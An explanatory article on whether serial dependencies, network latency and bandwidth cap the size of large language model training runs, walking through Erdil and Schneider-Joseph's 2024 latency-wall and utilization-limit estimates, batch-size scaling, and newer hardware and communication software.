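# Can new algorithms allow larger AI training runs once chips and networks stop improving fast enough?

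## Why training a model is partly a sequence of steps

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large matrices, and developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes far more FLOP than one chip can perform in a reasonable time. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, would have taken about 288 years on a single NVIDIA V100, a graphics processor (GPU) of that period.

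Developers therefore spread a run over many chips, and adding chips has been their main way of making runs larger. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the first Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind most large language models since, took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. But more chips only help with work that different chips can do at the same time, and some computations cannot start until another has finished. This is called a serial dependency. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argued that serial dependencies limit the size of a run that has to finish by a fixed date. They argued that better chips and networks can raise this limit only so far, and that any further increase must come from changes to the training algorithm.

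### One training step

A step begins with a batch of tokens from the training data. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to large training runs, gives the usual batch size for recent models as 4 to 60 million tokens. Each token enters the model as a vector, which in a large model is a list of around ten thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, each layer multiplies the vector by one weight matrix and then by another. (A real Transformer layer also contains attention, which brings in information from other tokens, but most of the arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices.) The output of one layer is the input of the next. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are compared with the token that actually followed to calculate the loss,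 a number that is lower when the prediction is better.

The backward pass then computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It starts at the top layer because the gradients in a lower layer depend on everything above it. Each matrix needs two multiplications, one for the gradient of its weights and one for the gradient of its input. A two-matrix layer therefore takes two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Only the two for the input gradients hold up the layer below, because the chips can compute the weight gradients later.

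Once the gradients are complete, the chips combine them over the whole batch. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then adjusts every weight a little, which completes one step.

Training has two serial dependencies. The first is between layers. Each layer needs the output of the layer below it in the forward pass and the gradient from the layer above it in the backward pass. The second is between batches. The forward pass for the next batch uses the updated weights, so it cannot start until the update is finished. With two matrix multiplications per layer in each pass, the whole run requires at least 4 × layers × steps matrix multiplications in sequence.

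### How many steps a run takes

For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and two of each in the backward pass, for a total of 6 FLOP. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 to be about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 4 trillion tokens and about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as many tokens, so training it takes a hundred times as much compute.

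Not every developer keeps to this ratio. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 tokens per parameter. A smaller model is cheaper to use after training, but for the same amount of training compute it must process more tokens, which takes more steps at the same batch size.

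The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size, so four trillion tokens in batches of 4 million take a million steps. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, and this works up to a point. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all possible training text, as a poll is an estimate of an electorate. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes the two extremes. When batches are very small, each update is mostly noise, and one update from a combined batch does almost as well as several small ones in a row. When batches are very large, two random batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic but barely improves the update.

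*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) describes the critical batch size as the size beyond which a larger batch no longer proportionally reduces the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. McCandlish and colleagues define it as the smallest number of training examples that could reach the loss (with tiny batches) divided by the smallest number of steps that could (with enormous ones). A run at exactly this size needs twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of steps. The change around this size is gradual, so a developer in a hurry can still save steps with a larger batch by using more compute. The critical batch size for large language models has to be measured by experiment, and much of the case for or against a limit on training runs depends on the result.

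### Four ways of splitting the work

Data parallelism splits the batch among groups of chips. Each group holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and runs its share of the tokens through it. The replicas exchange no data until they have gradients to combine, which they do with an all-reduce, an exchange in which every participant contributes its numbers and ends up with the total. Each replica receives roughly two numbers per parameter per step. This is a lot of data, but transferring it need not delay the step because, as How To Scale Your Model points out, the gradients of the upper layers can travel while the chips are still computing those of the lower ones. The batch size limits this method, since a replica with too few tokens cannot keep its chips busy.

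Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across chips, so each chip computes only a partial result. The chips must add their partial results together before the next part of the computation can start, which puts this communication on the critical path. The scheme of Narayanan and colleagues uses two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. No other method communicates as often, which is why, as Epoch AI notes, developers at the time used tensor parallelism only over the fastest links.

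In pipeline parallelism, a developer cuts the stack of layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and puts each on different chips. Each stage sends only one vector per token to the stage above and later receives a gradient of the same size. Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, was trained with 64-way data, 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism, on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. With the width and batch size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report for that model, their formulas imply that data parallelism sends about 23 trillion numbers per step across the whole cluster, while a simple pipeline sends about 0.7 trillion.

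Expert parallelism applies only to sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. The sparsity factor is the total number of parameters divided by the number each token uses, and only the parameters in use count towards the 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If a layer's experts are on different chips, the token's vector has to travel to the right chip in every such layer, in both directions.

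Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete. A single matrix multiplication can only be split along the batch or along either dimension of the weight matrix, and the only other option is to assign different multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert. Large runs combine the methods because each one moves more data the more heavily the developer uses it. None of them removes a serial dependency. In pipeline parallelism, all the stages can work at once, but on different tokens, and each token still has to pass through every layer in turn.

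### The pipeline bubble

Suppose a model has four stages. If the whole batch goes through in one piece, only one stage is active at any moment, and the chips are idle three quarters of the time. The usual remedy is to cut the batch into microbatches. With four of them, the first stage starts on the second microbatch as soon as it has passed on the first, and by the fourth unit of time all four stages are active. The last stage has then been idle for three units and has four units of work ahead of it, so it is idle for 3/7 of the forward pass, or 43 percent. The backward pass is the mirror image. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble, and as a share of the total it is

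(stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + microbatches).

Sixteen microbatches would reduce the bubble to 3/19 of the time, about 16 percent. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *GPipe*, using a 48-layer Transformer split into four parts across four of Google's TPU chips. Throughput was 1.07 with one microbatch, 3.2 with four and 3.4 with 32, on a scale where 1 is the speed of two chips with one microbatch. They found the bubble negligible when there were at least four times as many microbatches as stages. That is a little better than the formula suggests, partly because their system could do some of the backward pass's preparatory work during the idle time.

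The idle stages cannot start on the next batch because it needs the new weights, which cannot be computed until the last gradient of the current batch is in. (Some methods let the next batch start on old weights, but they change the training algorithm, and their effect on learning is a separate matter.) Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule by Qi and colleagues that uses the idle time to compute the weight gradients, which no other layer needs. It removes the bubble altogether if there are at least 2 × stages − 1 microbatches, or seven in this example, but it uses more memory. Good engineering can therefore mostly avoid the bubble, but the time a microbatch needs to get up and down the stack is harder to reduce.

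### Bandwidth, latency and Amdahl's law

Every message sent over a link takes a minimum time, called latency, however small the message is. Moving the contents takes additional time, which depends on the link's bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second. On a link with a latency of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, a 50-megabyte message takes about 1,001 microseconds. Splitting it across ten such links cuts this to about 101. A 5-kilobyte message takes 1.1 microseconds, and ten links cut this only to 1.01, because adding links doesn't reduce latency.

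A larger cluster has more links and so more total bandwidth, but each message still has a minimum delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put that delay at about 1 microsecond for a single message over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, and about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection within a server. Computation on a chip also has a minimum delay. On an A100, an NVIDIA GPU, they could not get a matrix multiplication below about 4.5 microseconds with standard software, however small the matrices were.

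The difference between a bandwidth bottleneck and a latency bottleneck matters most when a developer is willing to pay for inefficiency. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that the run uses, is typically inversely proportional in their model to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips run at half the utilization, so they do four times the work per second. When latency is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips do no more work per second than before.

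This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967: the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits how much adding chips can speed up the whole job. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one chip, and 95 of those hours are work that many chips can share. Nineteen chips finish it in 10 hours, 5 for the shared part and 5 for the rest. With 1,900 chips it takes 5.05 hours, and no number of chips will bring it below 5 hours.

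### Three months

A developer could in principle let a training run go on for years. Epoch AI observes that runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software risk becoming obsolete and developers don't want to release an outdated model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a run lasts three months.

If a training run must finish in about three months, the question is how many serial operations fit into that time. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the 200-billion-parameter model above, with its million steps, can spend 7.8 seconds on each step. If it has 100 layers, each step contains at least 400 multiplications that must follow one another. That leaves about 19 milliseconds for each multiplication, thousands of times the 4.5-microsecond minimum on an A100. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens. With the same batch size and number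 of layers, it takes ten times the steps, and the time available for each multiplication falls to 1.9 milliseconds. Larger batches or fewer layers would increase the time available, and lower latency would reduce the time needed.

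## The 2024 calculation of how large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated two limits. The latency wall, which is easier to derive, is the largest run that could finish in the given time no matter how many chips it used. The utilization limit is lower. Beyond it, moving data takes so long that the chips do much less arithmetic than they could.

### Deriving the latency wall

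Each step contains a chain of at least 4 × layers matrix multiplications. Suppose each of them, including any exchange of results between chips, takes at least a certain time, the latency. Then

time per step ≥ 4 × layers × latency.

A compute-optimal model with N parameters needs 20N tokens, which take 20N/B steps with B tokens in a batch. The run finishes on time only if

(20N / B) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ training time.

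Solving for N gives the largest possible model:

N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × latency).

The number of chips does not appear in the formula, so buying more of them makes no difference.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the latency at 9 microseconds. About half of this is the 4.5-microsecond minimum for a multiplication on an A100, and the rest is an allowance for the network. Epoch AI combines this value with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a run of three months, or about 7.8 million seconds. The numerator is 4 million × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10¹³, and the denominator is 80 × 120 × 0.000009, or 0.086. The largest model has about 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Its training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², which is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with the rounded figure.

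Such a run would take almost 2 billion steps, each a chain of 480 multiplications. Each step would have to finish in 4.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.8 seconds for the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

For any other values, the limit on compute is

(3/160) × (training time × B / (layers × latency))² / sparsity factor.

The square arises because training on more tokens also allows a larger model. If the batch size doubles, the same number of steps processes twice as many tokens, which is enough for a model twice as large. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it quadruples. Doubling the training time or halving the number of layers has the same effect. An error of a factor of three in any of these inputs therefore changes the answer by a factor of nine, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate is only good to within one or two orders of magnitude.

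The sparsity factor lowers the limit because the calculation assumes that a sparse model needs 20 tokens for each of its total parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. A sparse model at the latency wall then has as many parameters and takes as many steps as a dense one, but with a sparsity factor of 8, each token takes only an eighth of the arithmetic. The paper's baseline, however, lets the batch size grow with the square root of the sparsity factor, which exactly cancels the loss in the formula. According to the paper, nobody knows whether sparse models can really use these larger batches.

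Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* contains a second estimate with different inputs. It counts four successive multiplications per layer in each pass, because a real Transformer layer also has weight matrices for attention. Each step takes 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the multiplication itself and 9.2 for an all-reduce within a server. The batch has 60 million tokens, the rumoured figure for GPT-4, and the run lasts nine months. These inputs give a limit of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, for a model with 700 trillion parameters. If the all-reduce has to cross between servers, each step takes about 50 microseconds and the limit drops to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

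This is close to the first estimate, but mostly because the changes offset each other. A batch 15 times as large and a run three times as long raise the limit about 2,000-fold. The figures also imply a model of about 830 layers, each slower than before, so a step takes about 100 milliseconds instead of 4.3. This lowers the limit more than 500-fold. Both estimates use the same reasoning, so their agreement doesn't confirm it independently.

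### Why utilization falls much earlier

At the latency wall, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. A developer who wants to use the hardware efficiently therefore has to stop at a smaller run, even if latency is the only obstacle.

To keep all the chips busy, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give each layer its own pipeline stage and cut the batch into twice as many microbatches as there are stages, which is about what the bubble-free schedule requires. For each microbatch, a chip performs its layer's six multiplications, each of which takes at least the latency. With two microbatches per layer, a step therefore takes at least 12 × layers × latency instead of 4 × layers × latency. Steps that are three times as long leave time for only a third as many, so the model can have only a third of the parameters and train on a third of the tokens. This reduces the compute to a ninth, or about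 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Bandwidth lowers the limit further. When a developer spreads a layer over more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of the weight matrix. Halving the height and width of that piece cuts the chip's arithmetic to a quarter, but only halves the partial results it must exchange with other chips. Below a certain size, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. The number of tokens that a chip processes at once has a similar minimum. For each group of tokens, the chip normally has to read each weight's accumulated gradient from memory and write it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic if the group is too small.

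Both minimums are calculated for a node, a server with eight GPUs, because the slowest links are between nodes. An H100 node needs a piece of at least 26,400 by 26,400 weights and at least 591 tokens at a time. At full speed, that multiplication takes about 100 microseconds. A multiplication could finish in 9 microseconds, but the node would then run inefficiently. Because the limit depends on the square of the multiplication time, it falls by a factor of about 130, from 3 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

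These formulas leave out many details, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulator. For a run of a given size, it calculates the model's shape and the batch size from scaling rules. It then tries every way of dividing the work among a given number of GPUs, estimates how long a step would take with each, and searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They define the utilization limit as the point where utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain, though runs slightly beyond it are still possible.

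The table compares the simulated limits with those from the formula. The multiplication times follow from the authors' minimum sizes.

| Node of eight GPUs | Shortest efficient multiplication | Limit from the formula, dense model (FLOP) | Simulated limit, dense model (FLOP) | Simulated limit, sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | about 400 µs | 1 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | about 90 µs | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
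| H100 | about 100 µs | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 is newer than the A100, but its limit is slightly lower. An H100 node does about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100 node, while its network and memory bandwidth are only about twice as high, so it finishes a given piece of work sooner and then waits for data.

A dense model at the H100 limit would have about 13 trillion parameters, and training it in three months would take about 2.5 million H100s running at full speed. Nobody has run an experiment near this size. The limit is a theoretical estimate because testing it would take millions of GPUs.

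Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, also applied the simulator to the GTX 580, the gaming GPU on which researchers trained the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. In the simulation, 16 million of these GPUs, costing around 5 billion dollars, could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 80 percent of achievable utilization. AlexNet used two of them for less than a week. Some of the inputs are guesses, including the latencies, but the example suggests that in 2012 money limited training runs long before data movement would have.

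The gap is much smaller now. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, but at that growth rate it would take closer to four, or until 2028. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for a 2028 model. These are one person's estimates, since developers don't publish the figures. If they are right, the largest runs will reach the H100's utilization limit within about two years, although developers will probably use newer chips by then.

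### How much depends on the batch size

The growth of the batch size affects the result more than any other input. In the baseline, a dense model's critical batch size is about 4 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows with the sixth root of compute. It therefore reaches about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within the range that developers already use.

The sixth root comes from a conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason that as this gap narrows, it takes more tokens to detect which way to adjust the weights. The gap shrinks with roughly the sixth root of compute, so they expect the critical batch size to grow at about that rate. The number of layers grows almost as fast under the rule they use for depth, so batch size divided by depth stays almost constant.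 The formulas can therefore use fixed values of 4 million tokens and 100 layers.

If the batch size grows faster than depth, the effect compounds. A larger run can use a larger batch, which makes a still larger run possible. Suppose the ratio of batch size to depth grows as compute to the power a, and the limit with a constant ratio is R times the compute of the reference run at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The new limit is then

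R^(1 / (1 − 2a))

times the reference run. With a = 0.2, a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP moves up to about 3 × 10³¹. As a approaches 0.5, the limit disappears altogether. With a constant number of layers, this would mean that the batch size grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so that a larger model needs no more steps than a small one.

A rule published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the batch size grows as compute to the power 0.33, implies a value of roughly 0.2. The effect is even larger in the full simulator than in the formula, and the utilization limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Epoch AI also tried a rule by Zhang and colleagues, in which the batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47, or roughly as compute to the power 0.235 for compute-optimal models. That rule puts the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Raising the exponent on compute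 from 0.17 to 0.33 therefore raises the limit by a factor of more than 100,000.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the DeepSeek figure "rather optimistic". They point out that DeepSeek trained many of the models behind its rule on more tokens than is compute-optimal. The rule is also extrapolated across ten orders of magnitude of compute, from batches of 4 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP to batches of more than 7 billion at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is over a hundred times the largest in common use.

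A developer could also exceed the critical batch size and accept the waste, but this gains little. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size so that a run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps. Even an infinitely large batch could therefore only halve the number of steps, and the run would need more and more tokens as the batch grew.

Some later measurements make the baseline look less cautious. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size of the open OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a single batch size for the whole run, so they leave out the extra steps that small early batches require. However, the early phase was short, and the experiments cannot show where the plateau would be for a model a thousand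 times as large.

### Assumptions that make the limits too high or too low

Most of the other simplifications make the limits too high. The paper acknowledges this and describes its results as an upper bound on what a real run would achieve.

The simplified layers leave out attention. In a standard Transformer, attention adds multiplications that must finish before the layer's others can start. If there are four multiplications in a row instead of two, as in Epoch AI's second estimate, the latency wall is a quarter as high. A developer can avoid much of this by computing attention in parallel with the layer's other matrices, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. They also don't count some data movement that attention scores require.

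The calculation also assumes an ideal network, in which the latency of an all-reduce stays the same however many chips take part. Epoch AI notes that the latency in NVIDIA's standard software grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, although a network with direct connections between all nodes could avoid this. If the latency were 50 microseconds, as in the second estimate, instead of 9, the latency wall would be about 30 times lower.

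Real clusters already fall short of this ideal. *When Scaling Fails* (2026), a study of GPU clusters, found that many training jobs speed up well across a few nodes but plateau as more are added. The shortfall comes partly from insufficient peak bandwidth, but also from the network's layout and the way traffic spreads across it.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a similar problem in the training of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. The software sent many small messages, and their fixed latencies added up to slow the run even though there was enough bandwidth. The engineers combined the small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones. After this and other fixes, the system ran at about 80 percent efficiency on 4,096 GPUs, measured by how much faster the same job finished with more chips. At the reported speed, three months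 on that cluster would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, a two-thousandth of the H100 limit. The latency problem came largely from software, and the engineers could reduce it without changing what the model learned, so it doesn't show that the serial chain itself was already too long.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that no chip ever fails. If each of 2.5 million GPUs failed once in five years on average, one would fail about every minute. They expect failures at this scale to be difficult but "likely manageable". The developer still loses time saving copies of the run and restarting from them. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of machine-learning infrastructure, includes these losses and calculates the share of time left for useful computation. Each interruption reduces the number of steps that fit into three months, and the limit is proportional to the square of the time that remains, so a run that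 loses 10 percent of its time has a limit about 19 percent lower.

For sparse models, the 2024 calculation assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens and that each token goes to only one expert per layer. With uneven routing, some chips wait for the busiest ones. If a token goes to several experts, the chips must also combine the results, which requires more communication. The limits for sparse models are therefore less certain than those for dense ones.

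The assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter could be too high or too low. Compute at the latency wall is inversely proportional to this ratio, so a developer who trains on 200 tokens per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B, would reach the wall at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10³¹. A ratio below 20 would raise the limit. The calculation also assumes three months of training, and developers could raise the limit by training for longer.

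### Training for longer

Both limits grow with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run can be nine times as large as a three-month run without any new method. Training for nine months raises the utilization limit on H100s to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the latency wall to about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

A longer run is not always better, however, because chips and algorithms keep improving while it is under way. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware offers about 1.35 times as much performance for the same price. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of about 4 a year. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date and must use the chips and algorithms available when the run starts. Starting earlier gives more training time but worse chips and algorithms. The best length is one year divided by the natural logarithm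 of the yearly improvement factor, or about 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest worthwhile run, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Developers are already using up this reserve. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected them to reach the longest worthwhile length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. At the past rate of compute growth, a ninefold increase covers only about a year and a half.

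If chips stopped improving while algorithms kept their pace, the best length for a training run would rise to about 11 months by the same calculation, which would raise the limits by another factor of 1.6. Rapid progress in algorithms would still keep runs under a year.

### Training on fewer tokens

The other way to get past the limits without a new method is to train a larger model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. For a given batch size and number of layers, the latency wall limits how many steps fit into the run, and so how many tokens the model can train on, which is about 7 quadrillion in Epoch AI's example. The latency wall doesn't limit the width of the layers, so a developer could make them wide enough to double the number of parameters and train on the same tokens, at 10 per parameter. The run would then use twice the compute in the same time.

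The drawback is that the model learns less from each FLOP. Because 20 tokens per parameter is roughly the best ratio, a small departure from it wastes little compute, but a large one wastes much more. Epoch AI therefore considers this an implausible way around the latency wall, but doesn't estimate how much compute it would waste.

Developers may have to accept fewer tokens anyway. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much training data as it would have. With enough data, higher sparsity and 15 times the compute would together be worth about 30 times the compute of a 2026 model. The data shortage might reduce that gain to about 20 times. Losing a third of the gain would be tolerable, but the post's figure of 20 is a guess that no experiment has tested.

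A developer who is short of data can train on the same text several times, but this makes the serial problem worse. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), models trained on repeated data reached their lowest loss with smaller batches than usual. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 1 billion unique tokens, a small batch on fewer GPUs could beat a large batch on more GPUs in the same time. The best results could require prohibitively long sequential training. These models are tiny compared with one trained using 10²⁸ FLOP, but if the result holds for large models, a shortage of data would lower the useful batch size when developers need it to grow.

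### The authors' conclusion

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects, the links between chips, may allow training runs at most a hundred times larger, "assuming technology anything like the current paradigm". They write that the critical innovations beyond that point must come from machine learning algorithms. These algorithms would need to turn the serial dependencies between batches and between layers into work that chips can do in parallel, by using larger batches, which sparsity might make possible, and wider, shallower models. They add that this "may be quite difficult in practice".

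The conclusion applies to training like today's, in which every step uses the newest weights and every layer waits for the one below. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot rule out a very different learning algorithm. Without one, it considers faster growth in batch size the most plausible way past the latency wall, ahead of holding the number of layers constant. The Kempner Institute's post on Harvard research, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, also recommends larger batches as the practical response.

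Cost could limit training runs before latency does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars, and the latency wall is 20 times larger than that. The utilization limit is a more immediate concern. In its study of scaling through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the supply of power and chips would allow runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, which is a hundredth of the latency wall but ten times the utilization limit for a three-month run on H100s.

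## What faster chips and networks could do without new algorithms

The utilization limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP applies to the H100 in one kind of network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeated the simulation with imaginary versions of the H100 to see how much the limit would rise with better hardware. In one version, every delay inside the chip and in the network is a tenth as long. In another, any number of H100s can exchange data at the speed of NVLink, which normally joins only the eight GPUs in a server.

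| Hardware | Limit for dense models (FLOP) | Limit for sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink bandwidth everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Latency cut tenfold, unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

### Why latency and bandwidth have to improve together

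For a dense model, lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold, and higher bandwidth alone raises it twentyfold. Together they raise it 2,500-fold, far more than the hundredfold expected from multiplying the two gains. For a sparse model, lower latency alone does not raise the limit.

This is because latency and bandwidth each set a minimum duration for an efficient multiplication, and the longer one counts. On ordinary H100 servers, the two minimums are 9 and about 100 microseconds. Cutting the 9 to 0.9 leaves the 100 where it was. (The dense limit still rises a little, because the simulator adds delays to the time for the arithmetic, so even short delays cost some utilization.)

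Higher bandwidth reduces the 100 microseconds that the shortest efficient matrix multiplication takes. The paper considers the H100 SuperPOD, an NVIDIA system with 4.5 times the usual bandwidth between servers. The smallest piece of a weight matrix that a server can process efficiently shrinks from 26,400 weights on a side to 5,900, so a developer can spread each layer over about 20 times as many servers. Each server then holds few enough weights to fit in the chips' own fast memory, and can work efficiently on 16 tokens at a time instead of 591. Bandwidth would then allow multiplications as short as about 0.14 microseconds, but latency keeps the minimum at 9 microseconds, so getting the full reduction also requires lower latency.

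Once both have improved, even infinite network bandwidth would raise the largest possible training run for dense models only from 5 × 10³¹ to 9 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The gain in the table is larger than the paper's conclusion that better interconnects may allow runs at most a hundred times larger, because the two figures have different starting points. The table starts from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where bandwidth is the obstacle, and ends just over three orders of magnitude higher. The hundredfold gain starts from 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the largest efficient run when latency is the only obstacle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that latency can fall more than tenfold, because 0.9 microseconds is only several times as long as a chip takes to fetch data from its own memory. The limit depends on the square of the latency, so a tenfold cut makes it a hundred times higher. The paper's closing section applies the hundredfold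 figure to efficient training in general, but the larger figure is the right one for a developer with ordinary H100 servers.

### What has changed since 2024

Faster arithmetic does not raise the utilization limit by itself. When bandwidth is the obstacle and the weights sit in main memory, the paper's formulas make the limit proportional to

(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴.

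If the chips' arithmetic speed doubles and nothing else changes, the limit falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. This is why the H100's limit is slightly lower than the A100's. If all three quantities double, the limit quadruples.

The main change in NVIDIA's hardware since the H100 is that NVLink now joins a whole rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network, nine times as many as with the H100. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, which is twice that of an H100. The rack has 130 terabytes per second in total.

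According to the specifications in *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026), a GPU in the similar GB200 NVL72 can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink within its rack. Each group of four GPUs has four 400-gigabit-per-second network links out of the rack, which gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second. This is an eighteenth of the speed inside the rack, and no more than an H100 had in the 2024 calculation.

The formulas give a rough estimate of how much the limit would rise if such a rack replaced the eight-GPU server. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the rack's arithmetic speed as 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, or half that with the 16-bit numbers used in the 2024 calculation, and its memory bandwidth as 576 terabytes per second. Joining nine times as many GPUs raises the limit about 80-fold, and faster memory raises it another sixfold. But each GPU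 does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast with the same bandwidth out of the rack, which lowers the limit about 40-fold. Together, these changes raise the limit for dense models by a factor of about 11, to roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

This figure is about half of what the simulation gave for NVLink everywhere, but it is probably too high. The shortest efficient multiplication would take about 31 microseconds, only three times the assumed latency, so delays that were negligible on H100 servers would start to reduce utilization.

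Google has connected far more chips than this for years. A TPU v5p pod contains 8,960 chips. However, each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip has to pass through others. A large pod therefore helps more with bandwidth than with latency.

Several generations of faster links have clearly not reduced latency much. The 2024 paper used a figure from 2018, about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight GPUs. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured 11.0 microseconds for a small all-reduce among four GB200 GPUs, using the usual ring method in NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication software. The conditions behind the two figures are not identical.

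Better software has made all-reduces faster. In a typical all-reduce, the GPUs stop at barriers, where each one signals all the others and waits for their signals. Shen and colleagues found that a barrier takes more than a microsecond, and many all-reduce programs need two. They removed the barriers by using the data itself as the signal. In one method, each small piece of data travels with a flag that shows it has arrived. In another, the receiving GPU fills its memory with a placeholder value and waits for it to change. Removing the barriers cut the all-reduce to 2.37 microseconds. In their tests, the new programs came within 7 percent of the lower bound set by the links and memory, so better software can gain little more inside a rack.

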